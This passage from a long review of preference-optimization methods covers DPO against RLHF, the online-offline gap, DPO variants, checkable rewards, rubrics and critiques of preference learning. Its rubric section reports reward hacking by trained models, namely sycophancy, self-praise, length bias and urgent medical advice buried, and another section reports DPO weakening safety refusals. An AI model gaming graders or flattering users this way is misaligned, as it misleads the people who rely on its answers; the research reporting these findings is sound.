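IPO did better. For a given β it generally stayed closer to the reference model than DPO, and the largest IPO model showed little or no overoptimization. Azar and colleagues had argued that DPO's penalty would be too weak before there was evidence from language models. However, the experiment didn't vary how often the judges agreed, so it doesn't show that near-unanimous choices were the cause. IPO was also designed to stay closer to the reference model, so only the diagnosis of DPO counts as a prediction.

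### Why do fresh answers help?

DPO normally learns offline, from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas RLHF learns online, from answers that the model writes during training. Both get all their information about human preferences from the same comparisons, so the equivalence also implies that they should do equally well, but this turned out to be false.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that PPO beat DPO in every experiment they ran, on both dialogue and programming. They had first worked out how to improve PPO, for example by using large batches and slowly updating the reference model. DPO's early wins may therefore have come partly from comparisons with poorly tuned competitors.

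They also proved that every model PPO can produce minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO would never produce some of the models that minimize it. Suppose the reference model gives "Ramaphosa" and "Zuma" a probability of 50% each and "Nelson Mandela" zero, and the data contain one comparison, in which Ramaphosa beats Zuma. DPO's loss is at its lowest whenever "Zuma" has zero probability, even if "Mandela" has a probability of 90%. RLHF can't produce that model, because its optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so "Mandela" stays at zero. This is consistent with the original proof, because RLHF's optimum is still one solution to DPO's problem, but there are others if the comparisons leave some answers out.

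In a test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 11% to 23%, although the comparisons did not include it. The reward model also overrated some missing answers, but PPO's penalty kept their probability low because it applies to answers the model is currently writing, including those no judge has seen.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, asked whether missing answers explain the whole gap. They used the IPO loss for both kinds of training, so the choice of algorithm couldn't affect the comparison. They also used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. Online training generally did better at the same distance from the starting model, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The result is more convincing because they tried many settings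 for the offline runs and only one for the online runs.

To test the role of coverage, they saved every answer and label from an online run as a fixed dataset. Training on this dataset in its original order reproduces the online run exactly. When they shuffled the order, most of the online run's advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets, although the model saw the same answers. On the fourth, which came from Chatbot Arena, training on the shuffled data worked nearly as well as the online run. A little shuffling did no harm. It seems to matter that a model learns from answers similar to those it would currently give.

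Low-quality answers didn't explain the gap either. Tang and colleagues generated a new dataset with the best online models and trained the original starting model on it offline. According to the theory, the trained model should have been better than the models that wrote the data, but it was only slightly better than the starting model. They called this a case that "existing theory cannot properly predict", and suspected that the theory fails because it assumes a dataset containing every possible answer.

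Tang and colleagues also checked whether offline models are just bad at judging answers. Models trained to compare answers did judge more accurately than offline language models. But among the offline models, those that judged more accurately didn't write better answers. The online models wrote the best answers, yet they picked the winner in the original comparisons less than half the time. Other loss functions and larger models didn't remove the gap between online and offline models. Tang and colleagues concluded that fresh answers are essential, without fully explaining why.

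### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, thought this conclusion left the main puzzle unsolved. A reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO. It can lose information from them but can't add any, so its labels for new answers contain no new human judgement. They proved that if the reward model and the language model can represent the same scores and training is perfect, online and offline training give the same result, however little data there is.

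They then recreated these conditions as closely as they could. For the online version, a summarizing model wrote 25 answers to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom answers became a new pair for DPO. The offline version used the original human comparisons. Everything else was the same, including the loss, the starting model and the number of training steps. The online version still performed clearly better. A round of online training even improved a model already trained with DPO, with no additional human data.

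With the puzzle in this form, they tried to rule out earlier explanations.

| Possible advantage of online training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the model closer to the reference model | Regularize both versions in the same way | The gap remained |
| Extra examples make a good model easier to find | Nearly triple the number of examples labelled by the reward model | Almost no improvement |
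| Reward models make better use of varied data | Take all the answers from a single model | A further online round still helped |
| Reward models are better at judging unfamiliar answers | Compare them with DPO models used as judges | True, but they were better on familiar answers too |

The reward models learned to judge summaries better than the DPO models did, even though both had the same data and almost the same design. Swamy and colleagues suggested that judging a summary is a simpler skill than writing one and so takes less data to learn. RLHF first finds a fairly simple reward model that fits the comparisons, then looks for the writing model whose summaries it scores highest. DPO has to find a good writing model directly among a much larger set of candidates, including many that no simple reward model would score highest. Swamy and colleagues supported this explanation by showing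 that reward models much smaller than the writing model picked the best of several summaries about as well as full-sized ones did.

RLHF had relied from the start on people finding it easier to judge how well a task was done than to do it themselves. Swamy and colleagues proposed that something similar is true of neural networks learning from people's choices.

Their explanation also implied something it wasn't devised to explain. If writing is no harder to learn than judging, online training should lose its advantage. They first tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which are much simpler to write. Online training then improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most, compared with 10 to 12 points on ordinary summaries. Next they made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which counts the words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one.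 Judging by this score requires knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement, although further offline training still raised the score slightly, so the model hadn't reached its limit.

Both results could have gone the other way, so they are real successes, but they don't completely isolate the cause. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them, and an explanation based on missing answers would also predict a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to what the human wrote about a new post, so any theory in which online training depends on a good reward model would predict that online training fails. A stronger test would vary only how hard the judging rule is to learn, keeping the answers equally long and the judge equally accurate.

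The explanation also implies that the gap should disappear with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would teach even DPO to write well. Swamy and colleagues found that the gap did not narrow as they increased the data to the full dataset. They suggested that summarization may need far more comparisons than they had. That is plausible, but it also means their result can't count against the explanation until someone collects a much larger dataset.

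Tang and colleagues' shuffled data are harder to explain this way. A trained judge model had labelled all of those answers, so the dataset already contained the simple judge's preferences, yet offline training on it usually did worse than online training. Online training may work partly because the judge is easy to learn and partly because of the timing of the answers.

### Does a failed equivalence count as progress?

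Swamy and colleagues follow Popper in saying they can hope at most for an explanation that has survived attempts to refute it. Lakatos also required new predictions, some of them confirmed, and the research on DPO meets his standard too. Researchers kept the narrow core and gave up the assumption that a reward model and a language model learn equally well from the same data. The assumption that replaced it correctly predicted two situations in which the gap would close.

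The replacement wasn't ad hoc in Lakatos's third sense either, because it came from the programme's oldest idea, that judging is easier than doing, and this makes it better than a patch. A developer who only wanted to remove the gap could have gone back to generating fresh answers and changed nothing else.

The case against giving the programme much credit is that it created this problem. The gap became an issue only because developers had replaced RLHF with a method that needs less compute, and the usual remedy, which the Rufus-Air team adopted, brings back much of what DPO had removed. If that remedy had been the only result, researchers would be back where they were in 2022.

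In 2022 a reward model looked like a practical necessity for RLHF. DPO showed that developers could do without one, and its shortcomings then led researchers to ask what else the reward model had been contributing, which RLHF's early developers didn't know. If the researchers' tentative answer is right, DPO, which takes less compute, should work about as well as RLHF with a reward model where answers are very short or where judging an answer is as hard as writing one.

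Judged by the narrow core, DPO has been mildly progressive. Its theory led to some modest predictions about tokens and search, and a related analysis predicted that its penalty would be too weak. The most informative result came from the failure of DPO's central claim, so the programme as a whole deserves more credit for it than DPO's original theory does.

The broad core could gain more support. Swamy and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and they expect online training to have a larger advantage over offline training on tasks that require long plans, such as those given to AI agents. Developers have since moved towards reinforcement learning for such tasks, which fits their prediction, but developers had other reasons to do so. A controlled comparison of online and offline training on short and long versions of the same task would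 be much better evidence.

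## Are the many variants of DPO improvements or patches?

Work on why DPO falls short of RLHF produced testable explanations. Many more papers have set that question aside and changed DPO's loss function to fix a particular fault. There are now so many variants that the survey by Liu and colleagues lists three different methods called SPO.

Developers usually report that their variant beats DPO. They designed it to do so, so the variant counts as progress for the programme only if the reasoning behind it also led to another prediction that tests confirmed. Two faults have prompted much of this work: DPO can make the chosen answer less likely, and it tends to make answers longer.

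### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so training can lower the loss while making the model give the chosen answer less often, which a developer would not expect. Suppose the reference model answers "Ramaphosa" 40% of the time, "Zuma" 40% and something else 20%, and β is 1. If training takes "Ramaphosa" to 20% and "Zuma" to 2%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10. The model now names the right president half as often and gives some other answer 78% of the time.

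*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to an equally good answer, such as "It's Cyril Ramaphosa", but it could also move to a worse one, such as "Nelson Mandela".

Earlier papers had blamed limited model capacity, long answers or the fine-tuning stage before DPO when training made the preferred answer less likely. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers and showed that this can happen without any of those causes. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to as low as 39%, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained the small model OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" became more likely.

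Their explanation starts from how a model picks a token. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers (a vector) and has another vector for every token in its vocabulary. A token scores highly if its vector lines up with the text's. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which cancels whatever the two vectors have in common.

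Suppose each word is represented by only two numbers, the first of which shows whether the word is negative. Let "No" be (3, 1), "Never" (3, 2) and "Yes" (−3, −1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1). A step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and the score of "No" by 1, which widens the gap between them as intended. The step also raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the same theory:

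CHES = C · R − C · C

C is the sum of the vectors the model computes for the chosen answer, and R is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory implies that such pairs should cause more displacement.

To test this, they ranked the pairs in public preference datasets by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each set. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the ranking matched the amount of displacement perfectly for every model they tried. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs even made the chosen answers more likely. The number of differences in wording didn't predict displacement in these tests, although Pal and colleagues, who developed a variant called DPOP, had suggested that pairs differing by only a few words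 cause it.

Displacement can also weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt, and then used DPO to teach it to prefer refusals. The model already refused often, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on all the pairs cut its refusal rate from 74% to 33%. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores (adjusted for length), the refusal rate rose instead. Keeping more than about 15% of the pairs brought the problem back.

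DPOP and several other variants deal with displacement by adding an imitation term to the loss, which rewards the model for giving the chosen answer. Razin and colleagues found that such a term also prevented the drop in refusals, but that filtering the data raised refusals more. They add that DPO has often made models better at following instructions, so displacement may usually be harmless in that kind of training.

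This is a good result by Lakatos's standard. The theory implied which pairs would cause trouble, the test could have gone the other way, and a competing account failed it. DPOP's remedy works to some extent, but the evidence counts against the diagnosis behind it. The finding also complicates the advice to train on fresh answers. A well-trained model often writes two similar answers to the same prompt, so fresh pairs may be especially prone to displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025), which proposes another remedy, links the similarity of the two answers to the way developers now generate preference data. It reports that chosen answers become less likely on test data too.

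### Why answers get longer

RLHF tended to make answers too long even before DPO existed, partly because judges often prefer longer answers. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO's loss adds a second cause. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so length alone can make it large. If training makes every token 1% more likely, the log-ratio rises by about 1 for a 100-token answer and about 3 for a 300-token answer. Their variant, SamPO, samples the same number of tokens from both answers. They report improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO.

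In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park and Ermon (2024) instead used a regularization term to discourage length, and raised length-corrected win rates by up to 20%. The method in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) produced answers 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's. Producing shorter answers isn't enough to make any of these methods more than a patch.

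If Lu and colleagues are right that the loss itself favours length, DPO should lengthen answers even when the judges have no preference for long ones. We would not expect this if biased judges were the only cause. An experiment with length-balanced comparisons could settle the question.

### Six variants side by side

Some variants respond to neither of these faults. ORPO was meant to save a training stage, and KTO was meant to use feedback that doesn't come in pairs. The last column of the table lists what the reasoning behind each method seems to imply beyond the fix itself.

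| Variant | Problem addressed | Change to the loss | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOP | Chosen answers become less likely | Adds a term that keeps their probability up | Pairs with similar wording cause the fall (not borne out by Razin and colleagues' tests) |
| SamPO | Answers get longer | Counts equal numbers of tokens from both answers | DPO lengthens answers even with unbiased judges |
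| KTO | Pairs are costly to collect | Learns from single answers labelled good or bad | People judge answers much as they judge gains and losses |
| ORPO | Training needs a separate fine-tuning stage and a reference model | Adds a comparison of the two answers' odds to the imitation loss | One stage works as well as two |
| SimPO | The reference model takes up memory | Drops it, averages over tokens and adds a margin | Training stays stable without a reference model |
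| ξ-DPO | SimPO's settings are hard to tune | Rescales the gap and aims for a target | Developers can read a good target off the data before training |

### From SimPO to ξ-DPO

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024, is among the best known of these methods. Its loss for one comparison is

−log σ(β · [a(chosen) − a(rejected)] − γ)

where a is an answer's average log-probability per token, and γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should lead. Developers no longer have to keep a second model in memory. But without the reference model, a difference in length between the two answers would distort the comparison, which is why SimPO averages over tokens.

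The margin, γ, caused a new difficulty. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SimPO to train a model on pairs whose scores were close together. With β at 2, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the model's win rate from 3% to 49%. On pairs with wide gaps, with β at 10, the same change lowered it from 31.5% to 30.2%. A developer with a new dataset therefore can't easily tell whether to raise or lower γ, and usually has to search over many combinations of β and γ.

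Fan and colleagues borrow an explanation from the researchers behind AlphaDPO, another variant. In a length-averaged version of DPO, the terms for the reference model can be collected into a single quantity:

γ = β · [a_ref(chosen) − a_ref(rejected)]

DPO works out the margin γ separately for every pair. Suppose β is 2. If the reference model favours the chosen answer by 0.2 per token, γ is 0.4. If it favours the rejected answer by the same amount, γ is −0.4. SimPO uses the same constant for both pairs. Much of the tuning problem therefore seems to come from replacing margins supplied by the reference model with a single number that developers must guess.

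Some researchers responded by bringing back the reference model. AlphaDPO does this and adds a new setting, α. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model once with DPO or SimPO, then starts again from the original model and runs DPO with the first result as the reference. This raised scores by about 2.5 points on average on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model compares answers.

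ξ-DPO leaves the reference model out and changes the gap instead:

m = [a(chosen) − a(rejected)] / |a(chosen) + a(rejected)|

With average log-probabilities of −1 and −1.5, m is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. Multiplying both averages by β would not change m, so β drops out. Training moves m towards a target, ξ, by minimizing the squared distance between them. This also pulls back pairs that have already passed the target, which makes the model worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Fan and colleagues therefore added a rule that gives such pairs almost no weight. Without it, one model's win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%.

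Developers still have to choose ξ. Fan and colleagues recommend the 95th percentile of the gaps at the start of training if the dataset was built with a strong reward model, and the 99.9th if it was built with a weaker one. This is easier than searching over two settings, and it sets the target before training begins, which makes it something like a forecast. The results changed little when they varied the percentile, but the tests they describe used values close to the recommended ones.

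This chain resembles the problems that Carnap's programme made for itself. SimPO created the need to tune γ, and ξ-DPO created the need to protect well-separated pairs from a squared loss. But SimPO saves memory, and Fan and colleagues also report better results. Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.2% with DPO, 43.8% with SimPO and 47.1% with ξ-DPO. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 20.3%, 30.2% and 33.2%.

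If these leads are real, the detour had some value. But Liu and colleagues cite another comparison in which DPO consistently beat two methods that don't use a reference model. Comparisons by researchers who aren't promoting their own variant are better evidence.

### Twenty variants on one maths test

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the largest comparison of DPO variants. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model separately with DPO and each of 19 variants, using five random seeds per method, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO came first with 53.9% and DPOP second with 53.6%, while SimPO came last with 38.2%.

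Li tested 19 variants, and with that many comparisons, one could beat DPO by chance. Li therefore set the threshold for statistical significance at p < 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05. No variant beat DPO by this standard, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

Li concluded that the loss function matters very little, estimating its effect at about one point, compared with about 50 for model size. The choice of method mattered even less on other tasks. Five methods whose GSM8K scores differed by up to 19.3 points were within 0.54 points of each other on a harder maths test and within 0.47 on general reasoning tests.

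The study can't support a strong claim that the variants are equal, though. Li says that five seeds were enough to detect a one-point difference 80% of the time, but ORPO's 4.1-point lead wasn't statistically significant. Given how much the scores varied between seeds, ORPO would have needed a lead of roughly six points to reach significance.

Li also discovered that a bug had fed the data to the models in the same order whatever the seed. After fixing it, Li retrained five methods at this size and got the same ranking, but DPO's score dropped by 2.1 points and SimPO's by 4.8. In the 20-method comparison, 12 methods each ended with the same loss on all five seeds. This is hard to reconcile with the spread in accuracy that Li reports for every method, since the test itself involved no randomness.

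SimPO's poor result may also be partly due to its settings. Li used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, whereas Fan and colleagues used a β of 2 or 10. To reach Li's margin, the chosen answer's average log-probability must exceed the rejected answer's by 5, so its tokens must be about 150 times as likely on average. With a β of 10 and the same γ, they would need to be only 5% more likely.

At 7 billion parameters the ranking reversed and SimPO came first, but this depended on how Li scored the answers. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while lenient scoring accepts the right number anywhere in the text.

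| Method (7B model) | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.4% | 80.3% |

Under the lenient count, SimPO drops to fourth and DPO leads. Li acknowledges that formatting contributed to the reversal but still recommends SimPO for models of this size.

A maths test also can't measure most of what the variants are meant to improve. The training pairs came from a model's own attempts at maths problems, so they contained no human preferences, and an answer doesn't score higher on GSM8K for being shorter or more tactful. SamPO could therefore work exactly as its developers intended without raising the score.

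Li compares the result with research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a second network trained to distinguish its images from real ones. Lucic and colleagues found in 2018 that, under controlled conditions, most GAN variants did not significantly outperform the original, although many papers had claimed improvements. This precedent makes Li's result less surprising, though it isn't evidence about DPO. In either field, a researcher who tunes a new method carefully and runs the old one on standard settings is likely to find an improvement.

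### How much depends on tuning?

For DPO, tuning alone can matter more than most of the reported differences between methods. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) varied only β and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the best settings scored 295 points higher than the worst, enough to win 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the fine-tuned model it started from was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model worse than before.

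Good settings didn't carry over reliably either. When Mahadik and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the combination that worked best on one preference dataset was the worst on another. They trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But a comparison that gives every method fixed settings, as Li's largely did, can easily end up ranking the settings rather than the methods.

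Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, avoided this by tuning each of eight methods separately, with at least six values of β and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and the eighth won 87%. They concluded that once tuned, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. This may slightly understate how well SimPO and ORPO did. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 21.5% and 20.9%, against DPO's 19.0%, but the margins of error overlap.

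They also tested ORPO's central idea, that one training stage would do as well as two. When trained in a single stage, as its developers intended, ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length. With a separate fine-tuning stage first, it won 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. In another experiment, adding a β parameter, which the original lacks, improved it further. The prediction therefore failed, and ORPO improved as it became more like DPO.

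*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) gave each method the same tuning budget, with more than 3,500 training runs in all on models with 2 billion parameters. The table shows how often a larger judge model preferred the trained model to its starting point.

| Method | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| GPO | 64% | 49% |
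| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| EXO | 51% | 48% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

DPO did at least as well as the other five methods on both tasks. But Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, with new comparisons during training, which probably helped it. They used only 200 prompts, so each figure could be off by about six points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. They didn't test SimPO or ORPO.

*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2025) found that DPO, SimPO and a length-averaged DPO performed about equally well at their best settings but differed a lot away from them. A variant could therefore be worth using because it is easier to tune, even if its best result is no better. This would help a developer who can do only a few training runs, and Fan and colleagues claim this advantage for ξ-DPO.

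### What the variants have taught researchers

The best defence of KTO is that it can use data DPO can't. A company that has collected millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have no paired comparisons. DPO's higher scores in Spangher and colleagues' tests are irrelevant to that company, because it would have to pay for comparisons before it could use DPO. KTO solved a problem that existed before DPO, not one the programme created. But KTO was designed to let developers train on single ratings, so its success in doing so is not a novel fact.

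Comparing variants has also shown which design choices matter. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that four pairwise methods outperformed four pointwise ones. The pairwise methods, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, use losses that depend on the gap between two answers' scores. The pointwise methods push each chosen answer's score up and each rejected answer's score down separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the pointwise ones 13.5% to 17.3%. No other division of the eight methods into two groups of four produced as large a difference on any measure. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B. How a method calculated the scores made no consistent difference.

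They suggest that pointwise methods use up capacity on changes that a pairwise loss ignores, namely those that raise or lower all the scores for a prompt equally. The model could otherwise use that capacity on harder pairs. On an easy task it has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one it can neither fit these shifts nor rank the pairs well, so the gap between the methods should appear mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

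Gorbatovski and colleagues had already seen this pattern when they proposed the explanation. A smaller Llama model showed little difference between the groups on either an easy summarizing task or a harder set of general instructions. They then ran further experiments that supported the explanation, and the pairwise advantage held for two other ways of calculating scores. The explanation is therefore more than a description of eight results. It also predicts that if two methods, including ones nobody has invented yet, are both pairwise and well tuned, their other differences should matter little. Gorbatovski and colleagues limit the claim to fixed datasets of pairs, and they didn't test KTO.

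Judged by the narrow core, most of the variants are patches, though some are useful. The clearest advances came from Razin and colleagues, who explained a fault and could then remove it by changing the data, and from Gorbatovski and colleagues, in whose experiments most of the variants' claimed advantages disappeared. Neither advance required a new loss function, although Gorbatovski and colleagues needed existing ones to compare. It counts against the programme that researchers have put so much work into the loss function and learned that it matters less than the data and the tuning.

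Defining the core broadly doesn't strengthen the case for the variants, but it includes a method that did better in Li's experiments. At 1.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts at the problems reached 58.0% on GSM8K. That was about nine points more than DPO in the corrected runs and about four more than ORPO, the best of the 19 variants.

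## Is a rival approach doing better?

In Li's maths experiment, reinforcement learning on checkable answers beat DPO and all 19 variants. Lakatos's method calls for testing rivals against each other like this, but one win on a school maths test doesn't settle which approach is better. Lakatos also required a successor to explain what the older theory got right. The main success of preference optimization is that people tend to prefer the answers of models trained this way. A rival has to explain that success and also achieve something that preference optimization gave no reason to expect.

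The most obvious candidate for a rival is training on rewards that a program can check. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that preferences are the wrong target. Others want to help judges assess work they couldn't assess alone, for instance by having two models debate.

### Rewards that a program can check

The clearest demonstration is R1-Zero, an experimental model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and trained it on maths, coding and logic problems. A program rewarded correct final answers and the right format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

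The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each problem 16 times. It weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

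R1-Zero also began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches, although the reward covered only the final answer and the format. DeepSeek had skipped fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. The new habits fit that idea and were not directly rewarded, so they are a better candidate for a novel fact than the AIME score is. However, DeepSeek also reports that the pretraining text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned these habits from that text.

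Researchers still disagree about whether such training teaches anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Raising its success rate from 2% to 80% makes the model far more useful but hardly changes pass@256. The study concluded that the original models could already produce all the trained models' lines of reasoning and sometimes solved problems that the trained models no longer could.

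*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build longer solutions that it couldn't produce before. This might work by making each step more reliable. A model that gets each of ten independent steps right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts, but at 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised pass@256 above the original models' level, but it added guidance from a teacher on the hardest problems, so the reward alone may not explain the gain.

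Even if checkable rewards only make existing skills reliable, they have produced larger gains in reasoning than preference training has. But they do much less to explain why people like RLHF's answers. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and, at the end, reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | Just before the last stage | R1 |
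|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged preference) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (judged preference) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage barely changed the maths score but greatly improved the two preference scores. That stage mixed several rewards, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the reward models. DeepSeek had also trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs that another of its models judged using Arena-Hard's prompt format, which probably raised the score on that test.

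DeepSeek says that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. A program can check whether a proof's final number is 42, but nobody has a program that can check whether a condolence letter is kind. Some preferences can be checked by a program more easily than tact or good judgement. For example, DeepSeek discouraged language mixing by rewarding the share of words in the right language, even though this slightly lowered performance.

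### Rubrics as a middle case

Rubrics are an attempt to extend checking to such tasks. Someone writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, a judge model marks each as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For the South Africa question, a rubric might give 3 points for naming Ramaphosa, 1 for noting that the answer may be out of date and 1 for suggesting a source. "Cyril Ramaphosa" alone would score 0.6. GPT-4's fuller answer would score 1, even if it were followed by ten false sentences about Ramaphosa's career.

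Rubric training still uses a single score but usually grades one answer at a time, so it is part of the programme if the core is defined broadly and a rival if the core is defined narrowly.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions and had three stronger models recheck the grading. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

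The rubrics also left things out, which the strong judge didn't fix. The three checkers preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something and under 9% penalized faults, presumably because it is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way it could go wrong.

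This result gives some support to the narrow core, because open comparisons between whole answers showed a decline that the itemized score did not. However, all the judges were models and may share blind spots.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline in medical consultations. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The paper attributes the decline to adding up separate points, which lets a model make up for a serious omission with many small inclusions. When the same criteria were grouped, word for word, so that an answer had to meet several together, a third of the lost quality was recovered. Shortening the answers recovered almost none, which counts against the simpler explanation that length caused the decline.

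Other familiar problems have also recurred with rubrics, including overoptimization, the main weakness of reward models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and a bias towards long answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) links its results to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, and tries to limit it by randomly leaving out some criteria during training.

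### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would object to a reward model even if it predicted people's choices perfectly. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which may conflict, change over time or be bad.

A single score also assumes that people can rank any two options. Someone might be unable to choose between becoming a musician and becoming a lawyer. If the two careers had equal scores, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would settle the matter. For most people it wouldn't, because they have no common scale on which to weigh the careers. An assistant that picks the career with the higher score would be claiming knowledge that the person doesn't have.

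Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to align each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the user values and helps with a hard choice without making it. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against comfort.

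They also point out that RLHF already works somewhat like this. InstructGPT's labelers judged how well answers followed instructions, rather than which answers they would personally enjoy. On this view, comparisons are evidence about a standard, and RLHF succeeds when that standard suits the assistant's role. This view explains the older programme's success better than checkable rewards do, but it means the proposal would change everyday training less than its title suggests.

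In practice, developers might ask people to judge answers against a named standard and let different groups help set it. As an intermediate step, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest learning a separate score for each value and weighting the scores by context. For general assistants, they want systems that can reason about norms. Constitutional AI has some of these features, though a company wrote its principles.

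The argument does have a testable implication. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect reward models to generalize poorly from one context to another. The *Rufus-Air* team's reward model, for example, couldn't reliably score prompts with complex constraints or tasks for agents, but its fairly small size (8 billion parameters) may explain the failure equally well. A better test would have the same people judge the same pairs of responses twice, once by personal preference and once by an agreed standard, and then compare the resulting models in unfamiliar situations.

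So far the critique is a research agenda with few results. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. Researchers have evidently been slow to respond, but that doesn't show whether the criticism is right.

### Debate and amplification

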